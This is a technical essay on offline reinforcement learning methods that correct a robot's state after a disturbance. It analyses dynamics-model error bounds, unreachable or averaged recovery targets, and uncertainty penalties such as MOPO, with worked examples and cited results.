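Every term in the loss uses a recorded state and action, so $g$'s predictions elsewhere don't affect it. The loss is also an average, so it can stay low even if the model makes large errors on rare recorded transitions. Suppose one transition in a thousand comes from a walker that is about to fall, and the model's squared error on those transitions is a hundred times its usual size. The average rises by only about 10 per cent, although near-falls are the recorded situations most similar to those that state correction is meant to handle.

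Recorded data can also fail to show what actions do. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that if a behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state, a network can predict what comes next from the state alone, and so reach a low loss while ignoring its action input. They tested for this in four simulated tasks by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the model's output changed. It changed less where the expert nearly always moved in one direction, such as when approaching a block to push it.

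Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity to the action doesn't by itself make a prediction wrong. But it could seriously harm state correction, because a policy learns to apply too much torque if the model underestimates the torque's effect.

### A limit on the error at one query

A small error at a recorded transition limits the error nearby if neither the true dynamics nor the model changes too fast as the input changes. Assume the dynamics are deterministic, and let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state. Let $q=(s,a)$ be a query, $\bar q$ the nearest recorded state-action pair, and $d=\lVert q-\bar q\rVert$ the distance between them. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ on a region if moving its input by a distance $x$ within that region never moves its output by more than $Lx$.

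The error at $q$ splits into three parts:

$$f(q)-g(q)=\big[f(q)-f(\bar q)\big]+\big[f(\bar q)-g(\bar q)\big]+\big[g(\bar q)-g(q)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the truth changes between the recorded pair and the query, which is at most $L_{\text{true}}\,d$. The last is the same for the model, at most $L_{\text{model}}\,d$. The middle one is the model's error at the recorded pair, whose size is $\varepsilon$. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

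$$\lVert f(q)-g(q)\rVert\;\le\;\varepsilon+(L_{\text{model}}+L_{\text{true}})\,d$$

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) derives a tighter bound by using one constant, $L_{f-g}$, to limit how fast the difference between truth and model can change. This constant need not exceed the sum of the separate constants for the truth and the model. It can be far smaller, because a model that rises and falls by the same amounts as the truth has the same error everywhere. In the paper's example, a straight line approximates a curve over an interval. The largest error at a training point is 0.1161, no point lies more than 0.3633 from a training point, and $L_{f-g}$ is 0.1919, so the error anywhere in the interval is at most $0.1161+0.1919\times0.3633\approx0.186$.

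To estimate $L_{f-g}$, Knuth and colleagues draw extra samples of the true dynamics from the region where they want to trust the model. They fit an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes between random pairs of samples, which gives an estimate that exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability. They trust the model only inside balls of a fixed radius around training points. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) does the same, but bounds the error separately for each training point, so the bound is lowest near transitions the model fits well. An offline algorithm cannot draw extra samples outside its dataset. It can compute how fast its own network changes there, but it has to assume how fast the real dynamics change.

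The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. While Hopper is in the air, gravity pulls on it equally at every height, so a network that has learned this may predict well at heights outside the data. When its foot hits the floor, a tiny difference in height can change the next velocity abruptly. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump, so the bound does not limit the error there. A change in friction has a similar effect.

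The distance $d$ covers both the state and the action, and it depends on how one scales tilts relative to speeds. The small noise in SCAS shifts Walker2d's 17-coordinate state by about $0.003\sqrt{17}\approx0.012$. If the policy then repeated the recorded action, the query would be very close to the data, and the bound would add little to $\varepsilon$. But a correction generally needs a different action, and $d$ grows with that difference too. Larger noise would prepare the policy for harder pushes, but it would also train the policy on less reliable model predictions.

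### An example on a line

Suppose an agent moves along a line, and the recordings cover positions 0 to 1. There, the next position is $s+a$. Beyond 1 the floor is slippery, and an action has only half its usual effect:

$$f(s,a)=\begin{cases}s+a & 0\le s\le 1\\ s+0.5\,a & s>1\end{cases}$$

A model trained on the recordings learns $g(s,a)=s+a$ and has no error on any of them. Suppose a disturbance pushes the agent to 1.4, and the recovery target is 0.9. Solving the model's equation $1.4+a=0.9$ gives $a=-0.5$, but that action moves the agent only to $1.4-0.25=1.15$, which is still outside the data. Reaching 0.9 requires $a=-1$.

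The model error here is 0.25. It would be the same at position 1.01 with the same action, because the true dynamics change abruptly at the edge. The error is always half the size of the action, so a mistake about the effect of actions does the most harm when the agent needs a large correction.

Suppose instead that an action's effect falls evenly from full strength at position 1 to half strength at 1.4. The agent at 1.4 still lands at 1.15, but the error shrinks nearer the edge, to about 0.06 at 1.1. For actions between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, $L_{\text{model}}$ is about 1.41 and $L_{\text{true}}$ about 1.91. If the recordings include the action $-0.5$ at position 1, then $d=0.4$ and the bound is $0.4\times3.32\approx1.33$, more than five times the actual error. Knuth and colleagues' version, with $L_{f-g}\approx0.80$, gives a bound of 0.32, which is much closer to the actual error.

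### Choosing actions with a faulty model

On the line, only one action matches the target, and the model happens to be wrong about it. With many joints and a flexible network, the search can select an action because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a walker would end up leaning by five degrees whichever of 100 torques it applied. The model's predictions of the lean are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two degrees. The lowest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest predicted lean will be close to zero. An algorithm trying to bring the walker upright will choose the torque with this prediction because of the error, and the walker will still lean by five degrees.

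A real network makes similar errors for similar torques, so there are fewer independent chances for an error to make a torque look better than it is. State correction also limits how much better an error can make a torque look, because a prediction can at best match the target. Algorithms that maximise predicted reward have no such limit, and most of the evidence comes from them.

*Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of training a policy inside a learned model. One uses a plain regression. The other adds residuals, the differences between the regression's predictions and the recorded data, back onto the predictions. The policy trained with the plain regression received higher rewards during training but did poorly in the true environment. With residuals and 1,000 recorded trajectories, rewards in training and testing were similar.

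Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on simulated runs of up to five steps. Their method ends a run when it reaches a transition that looks unfamiliar, and subtracts a penalty where several models lead to different value estimates. Removing the penalty lowered the normalised score on the medium datasets from 107.0 to 69.3 for Hopper, from 92.7 to 66.0 for Walker2d and from 76.9 to 54.9 for HalfCheetah. They attribute the drop to policies exploiting prediction errors in borderline regions that the cut-off let through, which is plausible, though the scores alone can't confirm it. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) likewise states that optimising a policy directly in a learned model often results in substantial losses.

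*Beyond Penalization* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that a well-trained dynamics model is reliable enough for moderately unfamiliar actions. Its method, DOSER, uses the model to sort unfamiliar actions into promising and harmful ones. One experiment replaced the usual model, trained for 100,000 steps, with copies saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. On two HalfCheetah datasets, the early copies produced worse policies, and on medium-replay the results could fall below those of a variant with no dynamics model. The fully trained model was evidently accurate enough to be useful. But the early copies are presumably worse on familiar transitions too, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the final model is on unfamiliar ones.

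### Measured errors

Fang and colleagues also measured prediction error directly, by training models on one D4RL dataset and testing them on others from the same robot. For Hopper, an ordinary network had these average errors:

| Trained on | Tested on random | Tested on medium | Tested on medium-replay | Tested on medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.0058 | 0.1886 | 0.1473 | 0.1852 |
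| medium | 0.0630 | 0.0119 | 0.0563 | 0.0204 |
| medium-replay | 0.0339 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0236 |
| medium-expert | 0.0551 | 0.0104 | 0.0515 | 0.0093 |

The network trained on the random dataset has the lowest error in the table on its own data, but its error on the medium dataset is 32 times as large. An untrained hopper soon falls over, so the random dataset presumably contains little sustained hopping. The network trained on medium-replay, which covers practice from the first attempts up to medium level, has an error between 0.021 and 0.034 on all four datasets, even though medium-replay is the smallest of them. Training on broader data reduces accuracy on the medium dataset, however, where this network's error is nearly twice that of the network trained on medium.

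The increase was smaller for the other robots. A network trained on random HalfCheetah data had an error of 0.19 on that data and 0.66 on the medium data. For Walker2d, the error rose from 0.24 to 1.46. Fang and colleagues' own model is usually more accurate than the ordinary network, but when it is trained on Hopper's random data, its error still rises 39-fold on the medium data. In the same test on Walker2d, it is less accurate than the ordinary network.

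These numbers compare datasets and don't give a curve of error against distance. The preprint also describes the measure as a squared error in one place and an absolute error in another. If the errors are squared, a factor of 32 means that a typical prediction misses by about six times as much, not 32 times. (The preprint is visibly unfinished, with a blank where its abstract-style summary of the improvement should have a percentage.)

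One of their tests used samples closer to the perturbed states in state correction. They took held-out HalfCheetah samples, added noise to some, and compared each prediction's error with its energy, a score trained to be low for recorded transitions and high for others. The correlation was 0.79, so less familiar samples tended to have larger errors. Methods that use ensemble disagreement as a warning assume the same relationship, though *SUMO* (2024) reports that a search-based estimate works better.

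A situation can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in a new way. Nam and colleagues built eight test tasks from four existing ones, so that each part of the state and each action lay within the range of the training data but many combinations were rare. In Push-T, for instance, an agent pushes a block to a target position, and whenever the agent is far from the block, it moves towards the block. In the variant Avoid-T, the physics is the same but the agent has to steer around the block.

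Some models received the true state, so their errors could not come from misreading images. Their prediction error often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in tasks with precise contact between objects. It rose far less when the agent moved through free space, and in some cases not at all. This fits the bound, which does not cover jumps, because the error rose with contact even though each state and each action was familiar on its own. The runs lasted up to 25 simulator steps, so part of the increase may come from chaining predictions.

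Knuth and colleagues tested what happens when a controller relies on the model to get back on course. They trained a model of a simulated quadrotor on nine million transitions near hovering, with tilts of up to nine degrees, and planned flights with it. During a flight, a feedback rule solved the model at each step for the control that should bring the quadrotor to the next planned state. State correction trains a policy to make much the same calculation. The figures are the largest deviation from the plan, averaged over 100 pairs of start and goal:

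| Flights planned | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Within the trusted region | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Without regard to the trusted region | 4.29 | 10.59 |

Model-based correction removed most of the deviation inside the region but more than doubled the average deviation outside it. Knuth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is highly inaccurate outside the region. This interpretation needs some caution, because the second planner also skipped a check that a workable feedback control exists, and a few extreme flights raise its average (the worst deviation was 153). In a simpler two-dimensional system, feedback outside the region reduced the average deviation from 10.39 to 8.75. So correction with a poor model is not always worse than no correction, but it did not return the agent to its plan in either system.

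### Reducing the error at its source

The most reliable way to improve predictions in an unfamiliar state is to record transitions there. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to a supervisor's commands during demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course and the supervisor steers it back, so the recordings contain both the deviation and the recovery.

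The noise should resemble the mistakes that the finished robot will make. Laskey and colleagues therefore train a preliminary policy $\hat\pi$ on the first demonstrations, compare it with the supervisor $\pi^*$ over $T$ steps, and compute the covariance of the differences:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

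They scale this to the total error they expect from the final policy and draw the noise from a normal distribution with the resulting covariance. In one experiment, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle in a cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded in 79 per cent of trials when 30 of the demonstrations included noise, and in 49 per cent when none did. Doubling the scale of the noise lowered the success rate to 72 per cent, possibly because it made teaching the robot too hard. In simulated walking tasks, noise of a fixed size in every direction did poorly.

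DART trains a policy by imitation and has no dynamics model, so these results do not measure model error. Its data would still help a model, because the noise physically moves the robot into shifted states and the dataset records what happens next. SDC and SCAS only shift recorded states computationally, so the true next states are unknown. DART's noise also makes actions vary within similar states, so a network can no longer predict well while ignoring the action. Laskey and colleagues mention that engineers who fit models to physical systems have long added noise to control signals to make the data informative enough. But the noise has to be added during data collection, and modest noise covers only modest deviations.

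With a fixed dataset, an algorithm can only add assumptions. One is smoothness, which training can encourage by penalising a network for changing steeply. This lowers $L_{\text{model}}$ and prevents wild predictions just outside the data, but it does not change $L_{\text{true}}$. A model that always predicts the same next state has $L_{\text{model}}=0$ but is useless. The model on the line is also perfectly smooth, but its predictions are wrong beyond 1.

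A model's smoothness causes errors at contacts, where the dynamics can change abruptly. Fang and colleagues fitted several models to a one-dimensional function with sudden jumps. A network trained with squared error drew a slope across each jump and predicted intermediate states that never occur. Their energy-based model also takes a proposed next state as input and scores how well it fits. It can score two separate outcomes well and the states between them poorly, and this kind of model had the lowest error in the test.

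Known symmetries can do more, because they map distant queries to points near the data. If a walker's two legs are built alike, swapping them in the state and the action swaps them in the next state. A recorded stumble on the left leg can then also be used to predict a stumble on the right. Walker2d's state already uses another symmetry by leaving out how far the robot has walked, which doesn't affect the physics. However, a symmetry has to hold outside the data, which the data cannot confirm. Every recording between positions 0 and 1 on the line is consistent with the rule that an action has the same effect everywhere, but that rule fails at 1.4.

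Nam and colleagues describe a related structure in which, within one regime such as free motion or contact, each part of the next state may depend on only a few parts of the current state and action. A combination of state and action can then be new even though the inputs to each of these mechanisms are familiar, so a model that has learned the mechanisms correctly doesn't need to extrapolate. They say that learning the mechanisms from recordings alone is an open problem. For data centres, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) argues that physical laws reduce the number of dimensions a model has to learn, and so lower its largest error over all states and actions.

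Building partial knowledge of the dynamics into a model may not be enough to keep its predictions accurate away from the data. Knuth and colleagues designed their quadrotor model so that the state stays the same without control inputs, which left the network to learn only the effect of the controls. With this model, the quadrotor still failed to return once its flights left the trusted region.

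## When the recovery target is wrong

A walker can fail to recover even if its dynamics model is perfect. In the examples so far, the recovery target was sensible, and the walker missed it because the model mispredicted the effect of a torque. But the target can also be a state that no torque could produce from the walker's posture, or one that is not worth reaching. Running the same algorithm with the real simulator in place of the learned model would separate these problems from model error, because the walker would stop missing sensible targets but would still aim at bad ones.

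### Targets out of reach

SDC, OSR and SCAS all take the target from the states that followed the recorded state $s$, and train the policy to reach it from the perturbed state $\hat s$. The behaviour policy got from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, but there may be no policy that can reach $s'$ from $\hat s$ in one step.

Walker2d's state has 17 coordinates, and the policy controls only six joint torques. By varying six numbers, it can reach at most a six-dimensional set of next states from a given posture. The recorded $s'$ belongs to the set for $s$, but noise in 17 directions will generally leave it outside the set for $\hat s$. If the dynamics are linear, $s'=As+Ba$, then an action $\hat a$ that reaches $s'$ from $\hat s$ has to satisfy

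$$B(\hat a-a)=-A(\hat s-s)$$

The policy can reach the target only if the torques can produce a change in the direction $A(\hat s-s)$. Otherwise it can at best reach the state closest to the target under its distance measure, and that state may be a poor choice.

Suppose a trolley on a rail has position $x$ and velocity $u$, and a motor sets its acceleration $a$. In each step of a tenth of a second, $x'=x+0.1u$ and $u'=u+0.1a$. In the recordings, the trolley stands still at position 0, so the target is position 0 and velocity 0. Noise then moves the trolley to 0.01. Its next position will be 0.01 whatever the motor does, because the motor changes only the velocity. The squared distance to the target is therefore smallest when the next velocity is 0, and the policy learns to leave the motor off. The trolley never returns, although the model is exact and the policy minimises its loss perfectly.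 To get back it would have to roll left for several steps, and the loss penalises any leftward velocity. (Some simulators compute the new position from the new velocity. The best action then removes about 1 per cent of the displacement per step.)

Jiang and colleagues touch on this problem in a proof about OSR-v. Raising the value of a target has no effect if no action leads to it, so they assume that $s'$ is reachable from $\hat s$ because $\hat s$ is close to $s$. The trolley is a counterexample, since even a tiny shift in position makes the target unreachable.

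### How little noise the methods tolerate

If targets get worse as $\hat s$ moves away from $s$, large noise should hurt performance, and experiments on all three methods are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues varied the noise for SDC in a two-dimensional maze on a map 2 units wide, where test runs began up to 0.1 units outside the recorded area. Large noise lowered performance, which they attributed to targets too far from the predicted next state to guide the policy. With very small noise, the policy never trained on unfamiliar states and failed the task.

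Mao and colleagues also varied the noise for SCAS on the four larger AntMaze tasks. Performance was best at a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01, somewhat worse without noise, and much worse at 1. They suggest that without noise the policy could still avoid leaving the data but could not return to it as reliably.

The figures for OSR are more detailed. These are normalised scores on the medium-expert datasets, with the weight of the correction term fixed at 0.5:

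| Noise $\beta$ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.4 | 111.5 | 109.4 |
| 0.0001 | 87.9 | 112.3 | 112.6 |
| 0.001 | 94.6 | 112.9 | 114.1 |
| 0.01 | 82.3 | 17.1 | 83.3 |
| 0.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 16.8 |
| Conservative Q-Learning alone | 62.4 | 111.0 | 98.7 |

At a noise level of 0.01, Hopper scores far lower with the correction than without it. Jiang and colleagues use half that level, 0.005, for their main Hopper results on every dataset except the random one.

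Bad targets probably explain only part of the drop in performance. When Jiang and colleagues cut the weight of the correction term to 0.01, which nearly removes the targets from the loss, the Hopper score still fell to 46.3 at a noise level of 0.01 and to 20.6 at 0.1. OSR also trains its policy to maximise $Q$ at perturbed states, where $Q$ has not been trained, and that could cause much of the drop by itself.

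Whatever the cause, the methods work only when they train on states extremely close to the data. OSR's noise for most HalfCheetah datasets is 0.003 per coordinate, which moves a state by about 0.012 in total. If HalfCheetah's starting states are spread evenly over their range of 0.1 either way in each coordinate, a new one will typically be more than ten times that distance, about 0.15 or more, from the nearest of 1,000 recorded starts, though states from later in the recordings may be closer. A hard shove would take the robot even further from the data. The small noise settings therefore limit how wrong the targets can be, but they also give the policy no direct training for larger displacements.

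### What a copied action does

OSR's copied action labels cause a further problem. With linear dynamics, applying the recorded action at $\hat s$ gives

$$A\hat s+Ba=s'+A(\hat s-s)$$

Under the copied action, only the dynamics change the displacement. If the body is naturally stable, $A$ shrinks the displacement and the copied action is good enough, but $A$ enlarges it if the walker is toppling.

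OSR's inverse model, however, receives $\hat s$ and $s'$ but not $s$. Many recorded starts could have produced that pair, so a well-fitted model returns an average of their labels. Jiang and colleagues do not derive this average. The calculation below is not from their paper and uses a simple case in which a point moves along a line and its next position is $s+a$.

Take all the recordings that end at a given $s'$, and suppose their starting positions are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Noise of variance $\beta^2$ turns each start $s$ into $\hat s$, while the label stays at $a=s'-s$. For now, consider only these perturbed samples. A model trained on them by regression learns the average label for each pair:

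$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid\hat s,s']=s'-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\hat s,s']$$

The best guess of the original start lies between the perturbed position and the mean. For normal distributions it is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\hat s,s']=\hat s-\kappa(\hat s-m),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+v}$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid\hat s,s']=(s'-\hat s)+\kappa(\hat s-m)$$

The first bracket is the action that would reach $s'$, and the second term is the error. As the point moves away from $m$, the action should change by an equal and opposite amount, but the fitted model makes only a fraction $1-\kappa$ of that correction.

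For example, suppose the mean start is 0.8, the destination is 0.9 and $\kappa=0.5$. At 0.8 the model gives the correct action, 0.1. If noise or a push then moves the point to 1.0, it needs an action of $-0.1$ to reach 0.9. The model instead returns $-0.1+0.5\times0.2=0$, so the point stays at 1.0.

The less the recordings vary, the larger $\kappa$ is. With noise of 0.003, $\kappa$ is about 1 per cent if the recorded starts for one destination have a standard deviation of 0.03, and 90 per cent if they have a standard deviation of 0.001. A state with many coordinates has a separate $\kappa$ for each direction of variation. It is largest in the direction in which the recordings vary least, and a push in that direction also takes the robot off the data most easily.

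OSR also trains on the unperturbed transitions, whose labels are exactly right on the line, and these help near the mean. Suppose that $v$ and $\beta^2$ are both 0.01 in the example, so that $\kappa$ is still 0.5. At position 1.0, about two thirds of the training samples are perturbed. The correct action there is $-0.1$, and the model returns $-0.034$ when trained on both kinds of sample, compared with 0 when trained on perturbed samples alone. At 1.2, perturbed samples make up 97 per cent, because hardly any recorded transitions start that far out. The correct action there is $-0.3$, and the model trained on both kinds returns about $-0.105$.

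The calculation assumes a model flexible enough to fit every local average. A smoother network might do better than its labels.

One of Jiang and colleagues' ablations comes close to measuring how much the inverse model adds. They replaced it with plain imitation of the recorded actions and, in one version, apparently added noise to the states. Averaged over the three medium-expert datasets, noisy imitation scored 104.1, OSR without noise 104.7, and full OSR 107.4. Some of the Hopper and Walker2d entries in their table seem to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the averages. The inverse model may contribute something beyond noisy imitation, but the difference is about three points and the table doesn't include the spread across training runs.

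### What OSR's theorem assumes

Against this analysis stands Jiang and colleagues' theorem that, for $\hat s$ close to $s$, imitating the inverse model is equivalent to matching the behaviour policy's next states:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\pi_\beta)}I(\cdot\mid\hat s,s')\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\Big)\iff\min_\pi\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,\pi_\beta)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi)\big)$$

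The theorem assumes that, from any state, every state has a positive probability of coming next under the behaviour policy. For example, a walker lying on the floor would need some chance of standing upright one step later. This assumption rules out unreachable targets, but it is false for a deterministic simulator.

The theorem also needs the behaviour policy to behave almost the same way from both states:

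$$1-\delta\le\frac{P(s'\mid s,\pi_\beta)}{P(s'\mid\hat s,\pi_\beta)}\le1+\delta$$

Jiang and colleagues derive this from a limit on the difference between the two probabilities, which isn't enough because their ratio can still be large. For example, a probability of 0.002 is twice a probability of 0.001, even though they differ by only 0.001.

Even if one grants the ratio, the theorem provides less support than it seems to. Inserting the Bayes formula for the inverse model into the left-hand side gives

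$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\pi_\beta)}I(a\mid\hat s,s')=\pi_\beta(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid\hat s,a)\,\frac{P(s'\mid s,\pi_\beta)}{P(s'\mid\hat s,\pi_\beta)}$$

The sum lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, so the averaged inverse model equals the behaviour policy at $\hat s$ to within a relative error of $\delta$. (Jiang and colleagues use the same bound in their proof about OSR-v.) By assumption, the behaviour policy reaches nearly the same states from $\hat s$ as from $s$. The theorem therefore shows only that imitating the behaviour policy brings the robot back wherever the behaviour policy would have brought it back. When someone has shoved a walking robot, it is doubtful whether the behaviour policy would do so.

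The equivalence is also only approximate, and the approximation can hide the correction. On the line, a correct inverse model would shift every action by $-(\hat s-s)$. If the recorded actions vary much more than that, the shift changes their probabilities only slightly, and the change can fall within $\delta$. A policy that corrects and one that only copies are then both close to optimal by the theorem's standard.

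This is consistent with the calculation of $\kappa$. With tiny noise and varied recordings, the ratio is close to 1 and $\kappa$ is close to 0, so OSR's targets and labels do little harm. The theorem does not cover a robot pushed far enough for the ratio to fail.

### Averages of several good targets

A target can also be wrong because it is an average of good ones. Suppose an ant in a maze comes to a pillar, and half of the recorded runs pass it on the left and half on the right. Either route is fine, but their average leads into the pillar.

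Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a state often has several distinct continuations. But the practical version of SCAS uses squared distance, which averages them. For recorded next states $s'_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a predicted next state $y$,

$$\sum_i w_i\lVert y-s'_i\rVert^2=W\,\lVert y-\bar s'\rVert^2+\text{constant},\qquad W=\sum_i w_i,\quad \bar s'=\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i s'_i$$

The policy is therefore drawn towards the weighted mean $\bar s'$, even if no robot ever reached that state. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it also averages the continuations of neighbouring states.

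The weights help if one route is better. For example, if the left route is at $-1$, the right route is at $+1$, and the left route's value is 0.4 higher, SCAS's setting of $\alpha=5$ gives the left route $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of the right and moves the mean to $-0.76$. If the routes are equally good, the mean stays at 0, in front of the pillar.

OSR averages actions instead of states. Minimising its KL divergence with a normally distributed policy sets

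$$\mu_\pi=\mathbb{E}[\mu_I],\qquad \sigma_\pi^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_I^2+(\mu_I-\mu_\pi)^2\big]$$

If the inverse model outputs $-1$ for the left route and $+1$ for the right one, the policy's average action is 0, with a spread of at least 1. The divergence forces the policy to cover both actions, and a single normal distribution can do so only by also covering every action between them.

SDC is better protected because its generative model produces separate samples and MMD does not reduce them to a mean. Suppose half of the target samples lie at $L$ and half at $R$, and all the predictions fall on one point $y$. The part of the MMD that depends on $y$ is $-\big[k(y,L)+k(y,R)\big]$. For Gaussian kernels of width $h$, this is lowest halfway between the targets if they are less than $2h$ apart, and close to one or the other if they are clearly further apart. With a narrow enough kernel, SDC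 can therefore recover toward one side of the pillar. However, narrowing the kernel also makes the correction fade sooner when the prediction is far from both targets.

### Next states that a network proposes

The targets in SCAS and OSR at least followed some recorded state. An algorithm could instead train a network to output the most valuable next state and use an inverse model to find the action that leads there. *Estimating Q(s,s′) with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a method, D3G, which learns the value $Q(s,s')$ of moving from one state to a neighbouring one, without reference to the action.

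If the proposed next states aren't limited to what the body can do, the most valuable one for a falling walker is probably upright at full speed. An inverse model will still return a torque for that pair of states, because it cannot mark a transition as impossible. D3G addresses this with a forward model. The inverse model converts the proposed state into an action, the forward model predicts the state that action leads to, and training uses the predicted state to keep the proposals reachable.

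Suppose a point at 1.4 can move by at most 0.1 per step and the network proposes 0.9 as the next state. A good forward model would predict that the point gets no closer than 1.3, and the remaining gap of 0.4 would reveal the bad proposal. But an offline algorithm has to learn the forward model from the same recordings as the inverse model and the proposals. Since 1.4 is outside the data, the forward model may wrongly predict that the point can reach 0.9 in one step. SCAS only reweights recorded next states, so it can't invent a target, but the target can still be unreachable from the current state, as in the trolley example.

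### Targets that are reachable but not worth reaching

For SDC and OSR, a walker's stumble just before a fall is as good a target as its best stride.

When Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 in SCAS, which gives all recorded next states equal weight, the policy did clearly worse on the four larger AntMaze tasks than with $\alpha=5$. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 also lowered performance, probably because a few transitions with huge weights make training noisy.

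The ablation shows that the weights matter, but not that they matter for recovery. With noise of 0.003, most perturbed states are nearly identical to recorded ones, so the weights also affect where the policy learns to go from familiar states. Mao and colleagues compare the weights to those in advantage-weighted regression, a form of imitation that favors actions with better results. In AntMaze, where so many recorded routes lead away from the test goal, this effect alone could account for much of the gain. To isolate recovery, one would have to keep the weights on recorded states and remove them only from perturbed ones.

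Weighting by value also makes the target depend on the value estimate. SCAS computes $V(s')$ as the $Q$-value of the policy's action at $s'$, and that action may not appear in the data. An error in $Q$ can therefore give a poor target more weight than a good one.

A more basic objection is that returning to the data may be the wrong aim. In *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) criticise SDC for mechanically forcing the agent back while ignoring the reward it could earn at perturbed states. They say there is no evidence that returning is the best behaviour in those states. For instance, a push from behind might leave a walker in a faster gait that is stable but absent from the data, and SDC would train it to slow down.

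They propose to trade the distance from the target against the reward for the next step:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D\big(M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)),\,U(\cdot\mid s)\big)-R^\pi(\hat s)\Big]$$

$R^\pi(\hat s)$ is the average immediate reward of the policy's action at $\hat s$. The criticism is fair, but this remedy is doubtful for a robot that has lost its balance. Walker2d's reward is mostly forward speed, so a toppling walker could earn more on the next step by lunging forward, and then fall. In practice, their method trains $Q$ with an extra term rather than optimising this objective directly. Jiang and colleagues later called this term OSR-v and interpreted it as a preference for familiar next states, without the trade-off against immediate reward.

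Choosing soundly between returning to the data and carrying on would require comparing long-term values, which have to be extrapolated when the state is outside the data. SCAS avoids this by comparing only recorded next states with one another, so it can select the best recorded state to return to but cannot determine whether the walker should return at all.

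## Filtering recovery targets by model uncertainty

For each perturbed state, a correction method can propose a target and an action, estimate how uncertain its model is about the action's outcome, and then accept the correction for training, give it less weight or reject it.

With an ensemble of $K$ forward models whose mean predictions are $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, a common estimate of uncertainty is the disagreement among them:

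$$\bar\mu(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mu_i(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\rVert^2}$$

The algorithm can either discard corrections for which $u$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, or multiply each state's correction loss by a weight such as $w=e^{-u/\tau}$, which is 0.37 at $u=\tau$ and 0.05 at $u=3\tau$. It has to treat $w$ as a constant when it updates the policy. Otherwise the policy could lower its loss by choosing actions about which the models disagree, since that shrinks the weight.

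Zhang and colleagues train an ensemble for SDC, but their published loss has no such threshold or weight and responds only weakly to disagreement. Suppose the four predictions come from different networks and all the target samples lie at one point. If two predictions fall to the left of that point and two equally far to the right, the discrepancy stays below SDC's limit until that distance is about a quarter of the kernel's width, compared with a twentieth if all four are that far off on the same side.

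### Penalising uncertain transitions

Model-based offline methods more often apply uncertainty to the reward. *MOPO* (2020) introduced model-based offline policy optimisation, which trains a policy on transitions generated by an ensemble and lowers the reward where the ensemble is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the uncertainty penalty. With $\lambda=2$, a predicted reward of 3 with an uncertainty of 1 counts the same as a predicted reward of 1 with no uncertainty.

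Descriptions of $u$ differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that methods in this style typically use ensemble disagreement. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO uses the maximum standard deviation across the ensemble, the largest of the spreads $\Sigma_i$ that the individual networks predict. These spreads are meant to represent randomness in the environment, though they may also grow where data is missing.

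*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) sketches MOPO's theoretical guarantee. Let $G(s,a)$ be the change in expected later reward caused by the model's error at one step. A policy's true return is at least its return in the model under the reward $r-\gamma|G|$. Computing $G$ requires the true dynamics, so MOPO penalizes the reward by $\lambda u$ instead and assumes that $u$ is large enough to cover the model's error. Under that assumption, *MOPO* proves that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to states with low uncertainty.

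That guarantee helps little once someone has pushed a robot outside its training data. Any policy that brings the robot back has to pass through uncertain states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will match it. The penalty also applies to every action in those states. If it ranges only from 3.0 to 3.1 across the available torques, it hardly affects which one the policy chooses. It mainly discourages policies from entering unfamiliar regions in the first place.

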